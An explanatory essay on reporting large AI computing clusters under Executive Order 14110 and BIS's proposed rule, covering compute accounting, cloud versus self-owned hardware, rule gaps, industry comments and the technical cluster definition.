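# Reporting large computing clusters as a check on AI training on developers' own hardware

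## Why does training on a developer's own cluster leave no outside record?

Large AI models are trained on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The number of arithmetic operations in a training run gives a rough idea of how capable the model may be. In the United States, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report on models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Such a rule depends on someone being able to check the number. If a developer rents its machines, a second company has records that can help with this check, but no other company has such records if the developer owns the machines. The order also contained a separate duty to report very large computing clusters, regardless of who used them or why, which might have partly made up for the missing records.

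### Operations, chips and clusters

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The similar abbreviation FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second and measures the speed of hardware.

Developers train AI models mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), a market Nvidia dominates, and rival chips such as Google's TPU. These chips have circuits built for multiplying large grids of numbers, which makes up most of the work of training. No single chip could finish training a large model in a reasonable time, so developers join many into a cluster, a group of machines with AI chips networked closely enough to work on one job. A data centre is a building that houses one or more clusters. A cluster's peak capacity is the sum of its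 chips' rated speeds. Real runs fall well short of this peak because chips sit idle while waiting for data or for one another, and sometimes crash. The share of peak capacity that a run achieves is its utilisation.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from a start-up that released its first model in November 2026, has enough detail to work one case through. The main training stage ran on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips, each with a peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, which makes a peak capacity of about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The run lasted 21.9 days. The company used the cluster for other things for 1.7 of them, leaving 20.2 days, or some 1.75 million seconds. While training was moving forward the chips averaged 18% of peak, and only 77% of the time went into steps that survived into the finished model. So:

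6,144 × (2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s) × (1.75 × 10^6 s) × 0.18 × 0.77 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That figure is about a thirtieth of the order's 10^26 threshold. It excludes a later stage, in which the company used around 10,500 chips for four weeks.

The same total can be calculated from the model's size and the amount of text it read. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter (an adjustable number that the model uses on each piece of text) for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that the model reads. Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters and read 23.8 trillion tokens, and 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion is again about 3.3 × 10^24. This agreement matters for checking because a developer can keep its parameter and token counts to itself, but anyone who rented it the machines would also know how many chips it used and for how many days.

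### What a cloud provider knows

To bill correctly, a cloud provider has to know who the customer is, which chips they rented and for how long. For *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues reviewed providers' privacy policies and interviewed six commercial providers to find out what data they keep. Providers hold customers' names, billing addresses, payment details, IP addresses and access times, though a determined customer can fake much of this. They also record the hardware configuration requested and the hours of use, which a customer would find very hard or impossible to alter. Providers monitor power draw and traffic between machines to spot faults, and some monitor the activity of individual chips. Cloud services are normally designed so that providers can't see customers' code, training data or model settings.

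A provider cannot tell from these records alone which model a customer trained, or even whether the customer trained one. The same chips could have run a hundred small experiments, or a public chatbot for the whole quarter. The provider can estimate roughly the most computation that any single job should have used. It does this by multiplying the combined peak speed of the customer's chips by the time and an assumed utilisation, a method Heim and colleagues call compute accounting.

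The estimate depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. At 34%, the value Heim and colleagues use in one of their examples, the estimate for the Beam run would be about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly two and a half times the true figure. That is still accurate enough to place the run below 10^26 FLOP.

An operator doesn't have to assume a figure for utilisation, either. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for Nvidia to estimate it from counters on the chips, without access to the user's code. One job on 288 GPUs had reported a utilisation of 54%, but the counters showed 26%. The reported figure was about double because the training software had miscounted the operations in an unusual model design, and nobody was cheating, as far as the paper shows.

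An outsider with access to both the cloud provider's records and the developer's statement can compare them. Suppose a developer states that its largest run took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the invoices cover enough chip-hours for five times that. The gap doesn't prove the statement false, because the developer may have used the rest for experiments or for serving users, but it is a reason to ask. If the invoices cover only enough for 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the claim to have stayed under 10^26 looks sound for that provider, though the developer could have split the work between two providers.

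The provider's record is credible because the provider keeps it to bill customers. The provider wants payment for every hour, so it has little motive to undercount, and the customer cannot alter the record. I would still treat it with some caution, because leading developers have close partnerships with their providers, and Heim and colleagues note that no major provider publishes its exact procedures for measuring and billing use. Governments also don't automatically receive these records. Under the order, cloud providers were to report large training runs by foreign customers, while American developers reported their own.

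### When the operator is the developer

If a developer moves the same run into a data centre it operates itself, the run still produces most of these records, because nobody can keep thousands of chips on one job for three weeks without detailed logs. Reflection AI counted 103 recoveries from failure during Beam's main training stage, with a median of 9.7 minutes until the first resumed step, and its engineers kept a shared logbook of failures across shifts. Its scheduling software ranks every job and assigns it to particular machines. A developer would want all of this regardless of who owned the hardware.

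A developer that trains on its own cluster isn't renting chips from another company, so there is no invoice or contract showing how many chips it used and when it started. The developer also holds the logs that would have to confirm its statements, so a regulator who asks for proof gets another document from the same source. Even the miscounted job that Pedersen and colleagues caught ran on Nvidia's internal clusters, and outsiders know about it because Nvidia's researchers chose to publish.

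Heim and colleagues tried to close this gap by counting a company's in-house computing division as a provider, so that a developer cannot escape the rules by labelling its use "internal". This would usefully oblige owners to keep the same records as other providers, but the records would not be independent, because the developer would still be reporting on itself.

### Who owns and who rents

The best public estimates of who uses which machines come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that draws on company disclosures, financial filings and analysts' figures. The table takes its quantities from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and most of the arrangements behind them from its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Quantities are in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same rated speed, and cover research, training and service to users together.

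| Developer | Where its computing power comes from | Estimated use, end of 2025, in millions of H100 equivalents (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rents almost all of it, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) |
| Google DeepMind | Uses part of Google's fleet | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) |
| Anthropic | Rents almost all of it, mainly from Amazon and Google, and since 2026 also from SpaceX and CoreWeave | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) |
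| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Uses part of Meta's fleet, with some rented capacity | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Uses its parent's Colossus sites near Memphis, with some rented capacity | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) |

OpenAI and Anthropic are the developers that clearly rent computing power, and they are still signing new deals. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to rent 457 megawatts of AMD chips from the provider TensorWave for six years. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1 from SpaceX, which owns one of its competitors.

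OpenAI and Anthropic may not keep renting. Epoch AI cites reports that both want to invest in their own machines and that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026. OpenAI spent much of 2025 trying to build its own data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*, but changed course when it found that it would pay a heavy premium to borrow. It settled for designing a Texas site that SB Energy, a SoftBank company, builds and owns. The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips* describes talks about putting some 300 megawatts of OpenAI-designed chips in a data centre that OpenAI will lease from SB Energy. A developer with this arrangement rents the building but may not be a cloud customer.

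Some developers that own clusters also rent computing power. Meta has signed rental deals with CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius, and Google agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX from October 2026. The company that is now SpaceXAI trained its Grok 2 model in 2024 on 20,000 H100s from Oracle, so Oracle was in a position to know which chips were used and when. For a run on the company's own cluster, Colossus, before SpaceX took in outside tenants, no outside provider was in that position.

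A cloud company that trains models on its own hardware leaves no more of an outside record than any other owner does. Google holds records about Anthropic when Anthropic rents its chips, but when DeepMind trains a Gemini model, Google's records are about itself. Google's chief financial officer said about half of its machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025. Microsoft and Amazon also have in-house teams working on large models, though Epoch AI considers them well behind those at Google and Meta. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

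The ranges in the table show what information an outsider loses when a developer owns its machines. For OpenAI, Epoch AI started from the company's disclosure of its power capacity and could then check the result against reported cloud spending. Spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 implies about 1.64 million H100 equivalents, close to the 1.74 million in the table. DeepMind and Meta's lab have no comparable bill for the machines that their parents own. Epoch AI had to guess how much of each parent's fleet went to the lab rather than to advertising, search or outside customers, and in both cases the top of the range is more than two and a half times the bottom.

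Yet SpaceXAI, which also relies on its parent's machines, has the narrowest range of the five. This is because SpaceX had published chip counts and power figures for Colossus, Epoch AI had satellite images, and a single lab was using almost all of the site at the end of 2025. Ownership hid how Google and Meta divided their fleets much more than it hid the fleets themselves.

A duty to report clusters could tell a government where a developer's computing hardware is and how fast it could work, even if the government cannot see the training jobs run on it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms, partly because outsiders can detect and count it. A large cluster puts thousands of chips in one place and draws a great deal of electricity. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled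 Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) sketches how a developer could prove it had done no training above some threshold, by accounting for every job in its data centres until the jobs added up to the total capacity. To check that such an account was complete, an outsider would first need to know that capacity.

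## What did Executive Order 14110 require of cluster owners, and what became of it?

In a single sentence of *Executive Order 14110* (2023), section 4.2(a)(ii), President Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies, individuals and other organisations that "acquire, develop, or possess" a potential large-scale computing cluster. They had to report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

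Those verbs cover buying a cluster, building one and simply having one. The order didn't define them, which causes trouble when one company owns the building and another owns the chips inside it. The requirement depended only on the cluster's size, whatever the owner used it for. A cloud provider, a university or a bank with a large enough cluster would have had to report it, and so would a developer that trained models on its own machines. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the order applied an interim one that combined a minimum networking speed with a peak capacity of 10^20 operations per second.

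Two neighbouring provisions covered reporting on models and customers, but neither would have produced a list of the country's clusters. Section 4.2(a)(i) required companies developing "dual-use foundation models" (large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health) to report their training plans, who held the finished model and how they protected it, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. Section 4.2(c) required Commerce to propose rules under which American cloud providers would report foreign customers who trained large models with possible uses in cyberattacks.

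The order required developers to provide information "on an ongoing basis", but its sentence on clusters has no such phrase, so one report per cluster might have been enough to comply. This small difference in wording caused confusion later.

### The Defense Production Act

A president needs authority from a statute to impose duties on private companies by executive order. Biden used the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, after the Korean War broke out, to let the government steer industry towards national defence.

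Section 705 of the Act lets the president demand reports and records, issue subpoenas, take sworn testimony and inspect premises where he thinks this necessary to administer the Act. Congress specified that this includes studying whether American industry could support national defence. A 2012 order delegated the power to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that runs export controls and surveys defence-related industries. BIS explained this chain of authority in its proposed reporting rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal, on 11 September 2024. The proposed rule used only part of the power. It relied on owners' written reports, although an official with the right to inspect premises could in principle count the machines in a data centre.

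Lawyers questioned the legal basis soon after Biden signed the order. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* pointed out that the Defense Production Act's major powers all depend on its definition of national defence. The definition covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and directly related activity, as well as emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. The article left open whether compulsory reports about commercial AI models and clusters fit that definition.

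In its 2024 notice, BIS argued that makers of aircraft, tanks, missile launchers, surveillance equipment and cybersecurity software already use AI, and that the most capable models could improve these products further. It said the government therefore needed to know how many American companies were developing such models or had the hardware to do so, and whether the models were reliable and secure enough for defence work.

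This argument seems stronger for clusters than for models. Surveys under section 705 usually cover topics such as production, technology, investment and supply chains, and a list of clusters with their capacities is fairly similar to a list of steel mills with their tonnages. The red-team results that developers had to report, which included tests of whether a model could influence public events, are less directly connected to industrial capacity. Still, the duty to report clusters applied even to owners with no connection to defence, so a company could have argued that it went too far. No court ruled on the question before the order was revoked.

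The Act still draws broader criticism. Grabow (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for intervening in the economy. But his summary of the problem concerns subsidies to favoured industries, and asking a company for a data centre's address is a much smaller imposition.

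### The survey of January 2024

Under the order, the Secretary of Commerce "shall require" the reports, so companies did not have to submit any until Commerce asked. That is less direct than Morrison Foerster's description of the order as placing obligations directly on private companies.

Biden had given the department 90 days. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) says that the White House announced that month that Commerce was already requiring companies to report on powerful models and large computing clusters. The announcement seems to have referred to this survey.

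If so, BIS did ask about clusters, but it chose which companies to ask based on their models. A company with an enormous cluster and no large model of its own might never have received the questions. This matters less for developers that train on their own clusters, because a list of model developers ought to include them. The Act generally bars officials from publishing the answers, and the notice BIS issued that September doesn't even include the number of clusters it had learned about.

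### The rule that BIS proposed

BIS wanted to replace the one-off survey with a permanent requirement to report regularly. The rule would have applied to every "covered U.S. person", which meant American citizens, permanent residents, individuals located in the United States, and entities organised under American law, including their foreign branches. The definition of "company" was also broad and could include universities and research centres.

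Because this definition depends on the owner rather than the cluster's location, an American company would have had to report a large cluster that it ran in Norway. A separate subsidiary incorporated in Norway doesn't fit the definition. A developer might therefore have avoided reporting an overseas cluster by having a foreign subsidiary own it, unless BIS also treated the American parent as an owner.

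If the rule had been in force in April 2025, a company planning to bring a qualifying cluster into service that September would have had to email BIS by 15 April. The email would have had to cover any such plans for the next six months, up to 15 October. BIS would have replied with questions, which the company would have had to answer within 30 calendar days. If the answers were incomplete, the company would have had 14 days to resubmit them. It would have had 7 days to answer any clarifying question after that, though it could have asked for more time.

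The next notices would have been due on 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. Each would have covered the following six months, so BIS would have heard about the September cluster twice before it was running, assuming the company had made its plans by April and reported them honestly.

A company with nothing further to report would still have had to email BIS in each of the next seven quarters to affirm that it had no "applicable activities", BIS's term for large training runs and new clusters. After seven consecutive affirmations, it could have stopped until it had something new to report. If the company later turned out to have built a cluster in secret, BIS would have had a dated statement to use against it.

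The penalties were those that already applied to BIS's industrial surveys. Mayer Brown lists compulsory legal process and potentially a fine of up to $10,000 or imprisonment for up to a year. The fine is trivial compared with the cost of tens of thousands of AI chips. A year in prison is a more serious threat to the executive who signs the email, although a prosecutor would have to be willing to seek it.

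BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters at the time, all of them well-resourced technology companies. This estimate is surprisingly vague, given that BIS had surveyed the leading developers in January. BIS expected the reporting to take respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. It also expected more companies to exceed the thresholds as the industry grew, though the Secretary could raise the thresholds to limit the number.

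### Clusters already running

Biden's order applied to anyone who possessed a large cluster. In the legal text of the 2024 proposed rule, BIS changed this to anyone "coming into possession" of one, which is a one-time event even if the company then keeps the cluster for years.

A developer whose cluster had been running since the spring of 2024 would have had nothing to report, because by the time the rule took effect it would no longer have been acquiring, developing or coming into possession of that cluster. Nor would it have had to affirm that it had nothing to report, because only companies that had sent an earlier notice owed affirmations.

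The company with the September 2025 cluster would eventually have reached the same position. It would have reported the new cluster in October 2025. By January 2026, if it had no further plans and no training run above 10^26 operations, it could have emailed BIS to affirm that it had no applicable activities, even though it was operating a cluster above the threshold. After the seventh such email, in July 2027, it could have stopped writing to BIS while still running the cluster.

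BIS probably didn't intend this. In the explanatory part of its notice, it used the order's verb, "possess", and wrote that companies that "have developed" large clusters would have to report. It also expected a company to keep filing for as long as it met the reporting requirements. But elsewhere in the explanation, BIS described the trigger as developing a cluster or intending to develop one within six months. A court might have used the explanation to interpret the rule, but a company's lawyers would have started from the legal text, which supported not reporting.

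This is a serious gap for checking training claims, because a developer can start a new training run on an old cluster at any time without buying more machines. Adding "possessing" to the list of triggers, and stating that the duty continued for as long as the cluster existed, would have closed most of the gap.

### Four topics, all about models

After a company sent its notice, BIS's questions had to cover four topics: the company's training activities and how it protected them; the ownership and protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model); red-team results; and other information about model safety or national security concerns. BIS had taken these topics from what the order required of developers. None refers to a cluster's location or computing power.

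BIS would therefore have learned from a notice that a cluster existed or was planned, but the legal text did not guarantee that it would learn the cluster's location and capacity, which Biden had also ordered Commerce to collect. BIS could still have asked for both, because the rule allowed questions beyond the four topics and its phrase about national security concerns is loose enough to cover almost anything. As long as the order stood, BIS had to obtain this information somehow.

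An owner reading the draft rule couldn't have known what it would have to disclose about its cluster, and later officials could have stopped asking for that information without amending the rule. The draft also required BIS's questions to address all four topics, so BIS would have had to ask the owner of a cluster used for weather forecasting about its red-team results.

It would have been simpler to include the location and peak capacity in the notice itself. The company knows both, and BIS could have started comparing them with other information without first asking questions.

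### What the trade associations objected to

BIS took comments until 11 October 2024, and three trade associations representing large technology companies submitted theirs on the last day. They were mostly worried about how often companies would have to report and whether the information would be kept secure. None of them objected to reporting a cluster's location or capacity as such.

CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* asked for notices once or twice a year, with 60 days to answer questions. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) also wanted one or two reports a year, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted one. All three thought BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours was too low. Divided among 15 companies, 5,000 hours is 333 each, or about 83 a quarter, which is roughly two weeks' work for one person. The Chamber treated 333 hours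 as the most that BIS expected of any respondent, but it is the lowest average that fits the estimate, since five companies would average 1,000 hours each.

The associations may well have been right about the total. The Chamber pointed out that a company would need to bring together its lawyers and the people who manage computing infrastructure, build models, evaluate them, run red-team exercises and forecast customers' demand. But most of that work comes from the duty to report on models. For a cluster, the infrastructure team already knows the location and which chips it installed, and it can work out the computing capacity in an afternoon by multiplying the number of chips by their rated speed. Separating the two kinds of report could have met much of the objection.

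Less frequent notices would also have given BIS less information about companies' plans unless it changed the forecast period. With a notice every six months and a six-month forecast, BIS would still hear of most plans in advance, though only once. If the notice were annual and the forecast stayed the same, a company could plan and build a cluster in the second half of the year and not report it until it was running. The main stage of Reflection AI's Beam run took about three weeks, so a developer could train several models of that size before BIS received the report. An annual notice with a twelve-month forecast would be a fairer compromise, but companies' plans change a good deal in a year. CCIA's request for 60 days to answer questions seems easier to grant, because a cluster's location is unlikely to change in the extra month.

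SIIA also worried about start-ups. That worry is more plausible for AI companies in general than for owners of clusters above the threshold. The chips that Reflection AI used for Beam's main training stage had about a seventh of the peak capacity that would have triggered a report. A start-up that could afford seven times as much hardware could probably also afford the staff to report it to BIS.

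The objection to email was better founded. BIS proposed that companies email their notices to an ordinary departmental address. SIIA warined against the common practice of encrypting an attachment and emailing the password separately, since an intruder in the inbox would get both. It suggested a secure portal similar to the one the government's cybersecurity agency uses for software companies, with the information kept in an isolated system. CCIA also wanted a safer method. CCIA and the Chamber asked BIS to exempt the reports from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, while SIIA asked BIS only to clarify whether it would do so.

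The notice already described some safeguards. Section 705 prohibits officials from publishing the information unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to national defence. The rule also required email only for the short notices and affirmations. Companies were to submit their detailed answers in whatever form BIS prescribed, so BIS could have set up a portal for the most sensitive material without changing the rule. BIS had asked for advice on collection and storage because it accepted that the information was extremely sensitive. Even so, those short notices would have contained companies' plans for new clusters up to six months ahead, which rivals and foreign intelligence services would like to have. There was no good reason to collect these plans by email.

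Companies may have had another reason to be careful about what they handed over. Mayer Brown expected the reports to inform later policy and thought they could lead to further licensing controls on AI. Morrison Foerster had predicted that some companies would build clusters just under the threshold to avoid sharing sensitive information, much as Nvidia designed chips to fall just below an export limit. Cluster owners' incentive to do this looks weaker than Nvidia's, because exceeding the threshold meant having to file a report rather than losing sales.

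All three associations also noticed the problem with clusters in continuous use. SIIA asked whether companies had to keep reporting them, and the Chamber asked whether a company must report the same cluster again each quarter. CCIA proposed that, after the first report, a company with no new developments could affirm that the cluster was still operating without repeating the details. This was similar to BIS's own statement that companies with no changes could send a simple notification. CCIA's version would have given the government more information than the draft's legal text did, because affirming that a particular cluster was still running would have kept it on the list, whereas affirming no applicable activities would have let it drop off.

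BIS never published a final rule in which it could have settled these points.

### What the law requires now

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, after it had been in force for fifteen months. The quarterly reports had not begun. In its notice, BIS described only one demand for information under section 4.2(a), the survey of January 2024.

The revocation removed Biden's instruction to collect reports on clusters, but it didn't affect the Defense Production Act, which only Congress can repeal. BIS still surveys industry. Newsroom America carried an announcement on 16 November 2026 that BIS and the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) would survey about 500 manufacturing entities about what was holding back 3D printing in the defence industry. A Commerce Secretary could probably send the owners of large AI clusters a similar questionnaire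 without any new law. The doubts about the Act's scope would return, but they would be mildest for a survey limited to location and capacity.

The power to do this is temporary, because most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four sections that don't expire, and the section on gathering information isn't one of them. Congress let the Act lapse in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. If BIS's rule had been in force, a notice would have been due during the lapse, on 15 October 2025, and a company could have questioned whether it had to send one.

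Congress has since renewed the Act for a few months at a time, most recently in a stopgap funding law that Trump signed in early September 2026. The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defence production among the extended programmes. Authority under that law lasts until 11 December 2026 at the latest, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). The information power was therefore in force in late November 2026.

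Members of Congress have proposed longer renewals of the Act. Hill's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* proposed moving the expiry date from 2026 to 2031. A separate bill, H.R. 7688, would reorganise the Act, including the fund for projects under it and the committee that coordinates its use across agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. These proposals concern the Act in general, and no bill to bring back the cluster duty appears to be pending, although a minor one could easily escape notice among the many AI bills in circulation.

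Federal policy on advanced AI has meanwhile moved towards voluntary cooperation over finished models. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that gave officials until 1 August to design a framework for developers to work with the government before releasing a model. According to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), officials are to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected partners. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement, and Latham & Watkins conclude that it places no mandatory obligations on developers. The framework doesn't depend on training compute, so the government could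 run it without knowing anything about a developer's clusters.

State laws do depend on training compute. According to Latham & Watkins, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all define a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, the same threshold as in Biden's order. The definition applies to models, so owning a very large cluster doesn't by itself bring a company under these laws. No state appears to require owners to report a cluster's location and computing power, as the federal order did. A developer that trains on its own cluster calculates for itself whether it has passed 10^26 operations, and a state official who doubts the result has no routine report of the cluster's capacity to check it against.

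## Which clusters did the technical definition cover?

The interim definition in the Biden administration's order described a cluster as a set of machines in a single data centre, "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s" (100 billion bits per second). The cluster also had to have a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second (100 exaFLOP/s) "for training AI".

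Manufacturers publish several speeds for each AI chip, and the order didn't specify which one to use. With Nvidia's newest chip, Rubin, an owner would reach the threshold at 25,000 chips using one speed and at about 2,900 using another.

### The network

Training needs a fast network because the chips have to keep exchanging results. In one common arrangement, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on a different part of the data. After every step, the groups add together the changes each has calculated, and no group can continue until it has the total. Patel and Nishball (2024) estimate in *100,000 H100 Clusters* that copying an H100's full 80-gigabyte memory to another chip takes about 1.6 seconds at 400 Gbit/s. At 10 Gbit/s it would take more than a minute. Chips don't exchange their whole memory at every step, but a step may last only a couple of seconds, so chips on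 a slow network would spend most of their time waiting.

The networking test was therefore a way to exclude large collections of chips that couldn't work well together on one model. Epoch AI notes that companies build many GPU clusters for purposes other than AI, and that some lack the network needed for the most demanding AI work. A film studio's rendering farm is a plausible example, because each machine can draw its own frame without data from the others.

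"Transitively connected" means that machines joined by a chain of fast links belong to the same cluster. If machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, all three are in one cluster. Without the word "transitively", the definition would have covered almost no clusters, because chips in a large cluster connect through layers of switches and few are cabled directly to each other.

AI clusters passed the test easily in 2023 and still do. Nvidia pairs its older A100 chips with HDR InfiniBand, a network that runs at 200 Gbit/s per port, and its H100s with NDR InfiniBand, which runs at 400. The GB300, the chip that Reflection AI used for its Beam model, comes with an 800 Gbit/s port for each GPU, according to OpenZeka's *NVIDIA DGX GB300*. Nvidia's figures for Rubin work out to about 1,800 Gbit/s per chip in each direction. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes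 a network that joins 134,000 TPU 8t chips, Google's newest for training, with a total bandwidth of 47 million Gbit/s, or at least 350 per chip.

BIS's 2024 proposed rule raised the network speed threshold from 100 to 300 Gbit/s. Network ports normally come in speeds of 100, 200, 400 and 800 Gbit/s, so the change would mostly have removed clusters with 200 Gbit/s ports, the A100 generation. The government would have missed little, since it takes about 320,000 A100s to reach 10^20 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that was then standard for training. The higher threshold also made the definition less likely to cover a hall of ordinary servers by accident.

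An owner could have tried to avoid the definition by fitting slower ports to new chips. The result would have depended on whether BIS measured network speed per port, per chip or per server, which neither the order nor the draft specified. For example, a server with eight 200 Gbit/s ports has 1,600 Gbit/s in total.

The same ambiguity affects very large clusters, because some parts of their networks are slower than others. Connecting every chip to every other at full speed would be extremely expensive. Patel and Nishball describe a design for about 98,000 H100s in four "islands" of 24,576 chips, with full bandwidth within each island and a seventh of that between islands. A chip with a 400 Gbit/s port would have a share of about 57 Gbit/s for traffic to other islands.

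If BIS had looked at that share, the four islands would have counted as separate clusters, each below half the threshold. If it had looked at the speed of individual cables, all four would have counted as one cluster, because the slowdown between islands comes from having fewer cables, not slower ones. The word "transitively" favours looking at the cables, which also makes more sense for a government interested in training, because developers arrange their work so that as little communication as possible crosses between islands.

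Defining a cluster by its cables can also group machines that never work together, such as those used by a hundred separate customers in one cloud data centre. This matters little in a report on capacity, because the owner could later put all the machines on one job.

### Peak capacity "for training AI"

"Theoretical maximum" means peak capacity, which overstates what a real run achieves. Patel and Nishball put utilisation at up to 40% of peak for models with a trillion parameters, and at up to 35% when developers use faster, less precise arithmetic. Anyone with a purchase record and a datasheet can check the peak, whereas actual speed depends on each owner's software, and an outsider would have to trust the owner's measurements.

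The more natural reading of "for training AI" is that it describes the kind of capacity that counts, because the words come directly after the number of operations. They could also mean that the owner had to use the cluster for training, but that would have exempted a company that used 150,000 H100s only to answer chatbot questions. Such an exemption would have made little sense, since the company could start training on them the next week. The words do exclude hardware that can't train AI, however fast it is. A bitcoin mine, for example, performs enormous numbers of integer operations, but its chips can do only one fixed calculation.

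The definition counted integer operations as well as floating-point ones, which stopped owners from arguing about which type their chips used. An H100 runs both at the same speed in 8-bit, but a GB300 runs integer operations much more slowly. For a rack of 72 GB300 chips, Nvidia lists 720 thousand trillion floating-point operations per second and 24 thousand trillion integer operations.

The order defined a floating-point operation more loosely than it needed to. It included any "mathematical operation or assignment" involving such numbers, and an assignment just stores a value. Manufacturers count only multiplications and additions when they rate their chips. AI chips do these in pairs, multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. An owner could have argued that this pair, called a multiply-accumulate, was one mathematical operation, which would have halved its cluster's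 calculated capacity. BIS prevented this in the 2024 proposed rule by counting the pair as two operations, as the industry does. The order also referred to a capacity "of" 10^20, which read literally would have covered almost no cluster, so BIS changed the wording to "greater than" 10^20.

### Number formats and sparsity

A computer stores each number in a fixed quantity of binary digits, or bits. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 different values, 8 bits 256 and 4 bits 16. Shorter numbers are less precise, but they take less memory and need smaller circuits, so a chip can do more operations with them each second. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Rubin is more than four times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and twice as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones.

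Developers used to train mostly in 16-bit. By mid-2024, according to Patel and Nishball, AI labs were also using 8-bit for very large runs. A run can mix formats, using short numbers for most multiplications and longer ones where rounding errors would build up. Training in 4-bit is newer. Nvidia's claim that its 4-bit format is often within about 1% of the accuracy of 8-bit applies to running finished models. But Nvidia also publishes a 4-bit training speed for its Rubin chips, so their owners could hardly argue that 4-bit speed is irrelevant to training.

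Sparsity is another way to raise a chip's rated speed. Many of the numbers in a trained model matter so little that a developer can set them to zero. Nvidia's chips can skip multiplications by these zeros if there are two in every group of four numbers. This doubles the speed of standard operations on the H100, according to Nvidia's description of the chip's design. Developers seldom train large models this way, partly because they don't know at the start which numbers won't matter. A speed without sparsity is called a dense speed.

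Nvidia's specifications list the H100's 16-bit speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second. According to a footnote on Nvidia's datasheet, that figure includes sparsity, and the speed without it is half as high, or about 990 trillion.

This footnote accounts for an estimate that Morrison Foerster published soon after Biden signed the order. The law firm told its clients that a cluster of around 50,000 H100s would meet the threshold in 16-bit arithmetic. It had divided 10^20 by 1,979 trillion, the H100's 16-bit figure with sparsity. Without sparsity, the answer is about 101,000. BIS's phrase "without sparsity" would have ruled out the firm's calculation, but the estimate could still have been correct, because 50,000 is also the answer for dense 8-bit arithmetic.

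### How many chips make 10^20?

The table shows how many chips it takes to reach the threshold at their dense speeds, rounded to the nearest hundred. The speed ratings come from Nvidia, Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* and, for the TPU 8t, Gupta and Mugazambi.

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 101,100 | 50,500 | No 4-bit rating |
| Nvidia GB300 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 6,700 |
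| Nvidia Rubin | 25,000 | 5,700 | 2,900 |
| Google TPU7x | 43,300 | 21,700 | No 4-bit rating |
| Google TPU 8t | Not given | Not given | 7,900 |

The 16-bit figure in the GB300 row involves some interpretation. Nvidia's specification for the rack works out at 5 petaFLOP/s per chip (a petaFLOP/s is 10^15 operations per second). This appears to include sparsity, because Reflection AI took the chip's peak to be 2.25 petaFLOP/s, so the table uses half of Nvidia's figure. *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, by SemiAnalysis, gives the dense 4-bit speed as 15 petaFLOP/s. Nvidia labels all the Rubin figures used here as dense.

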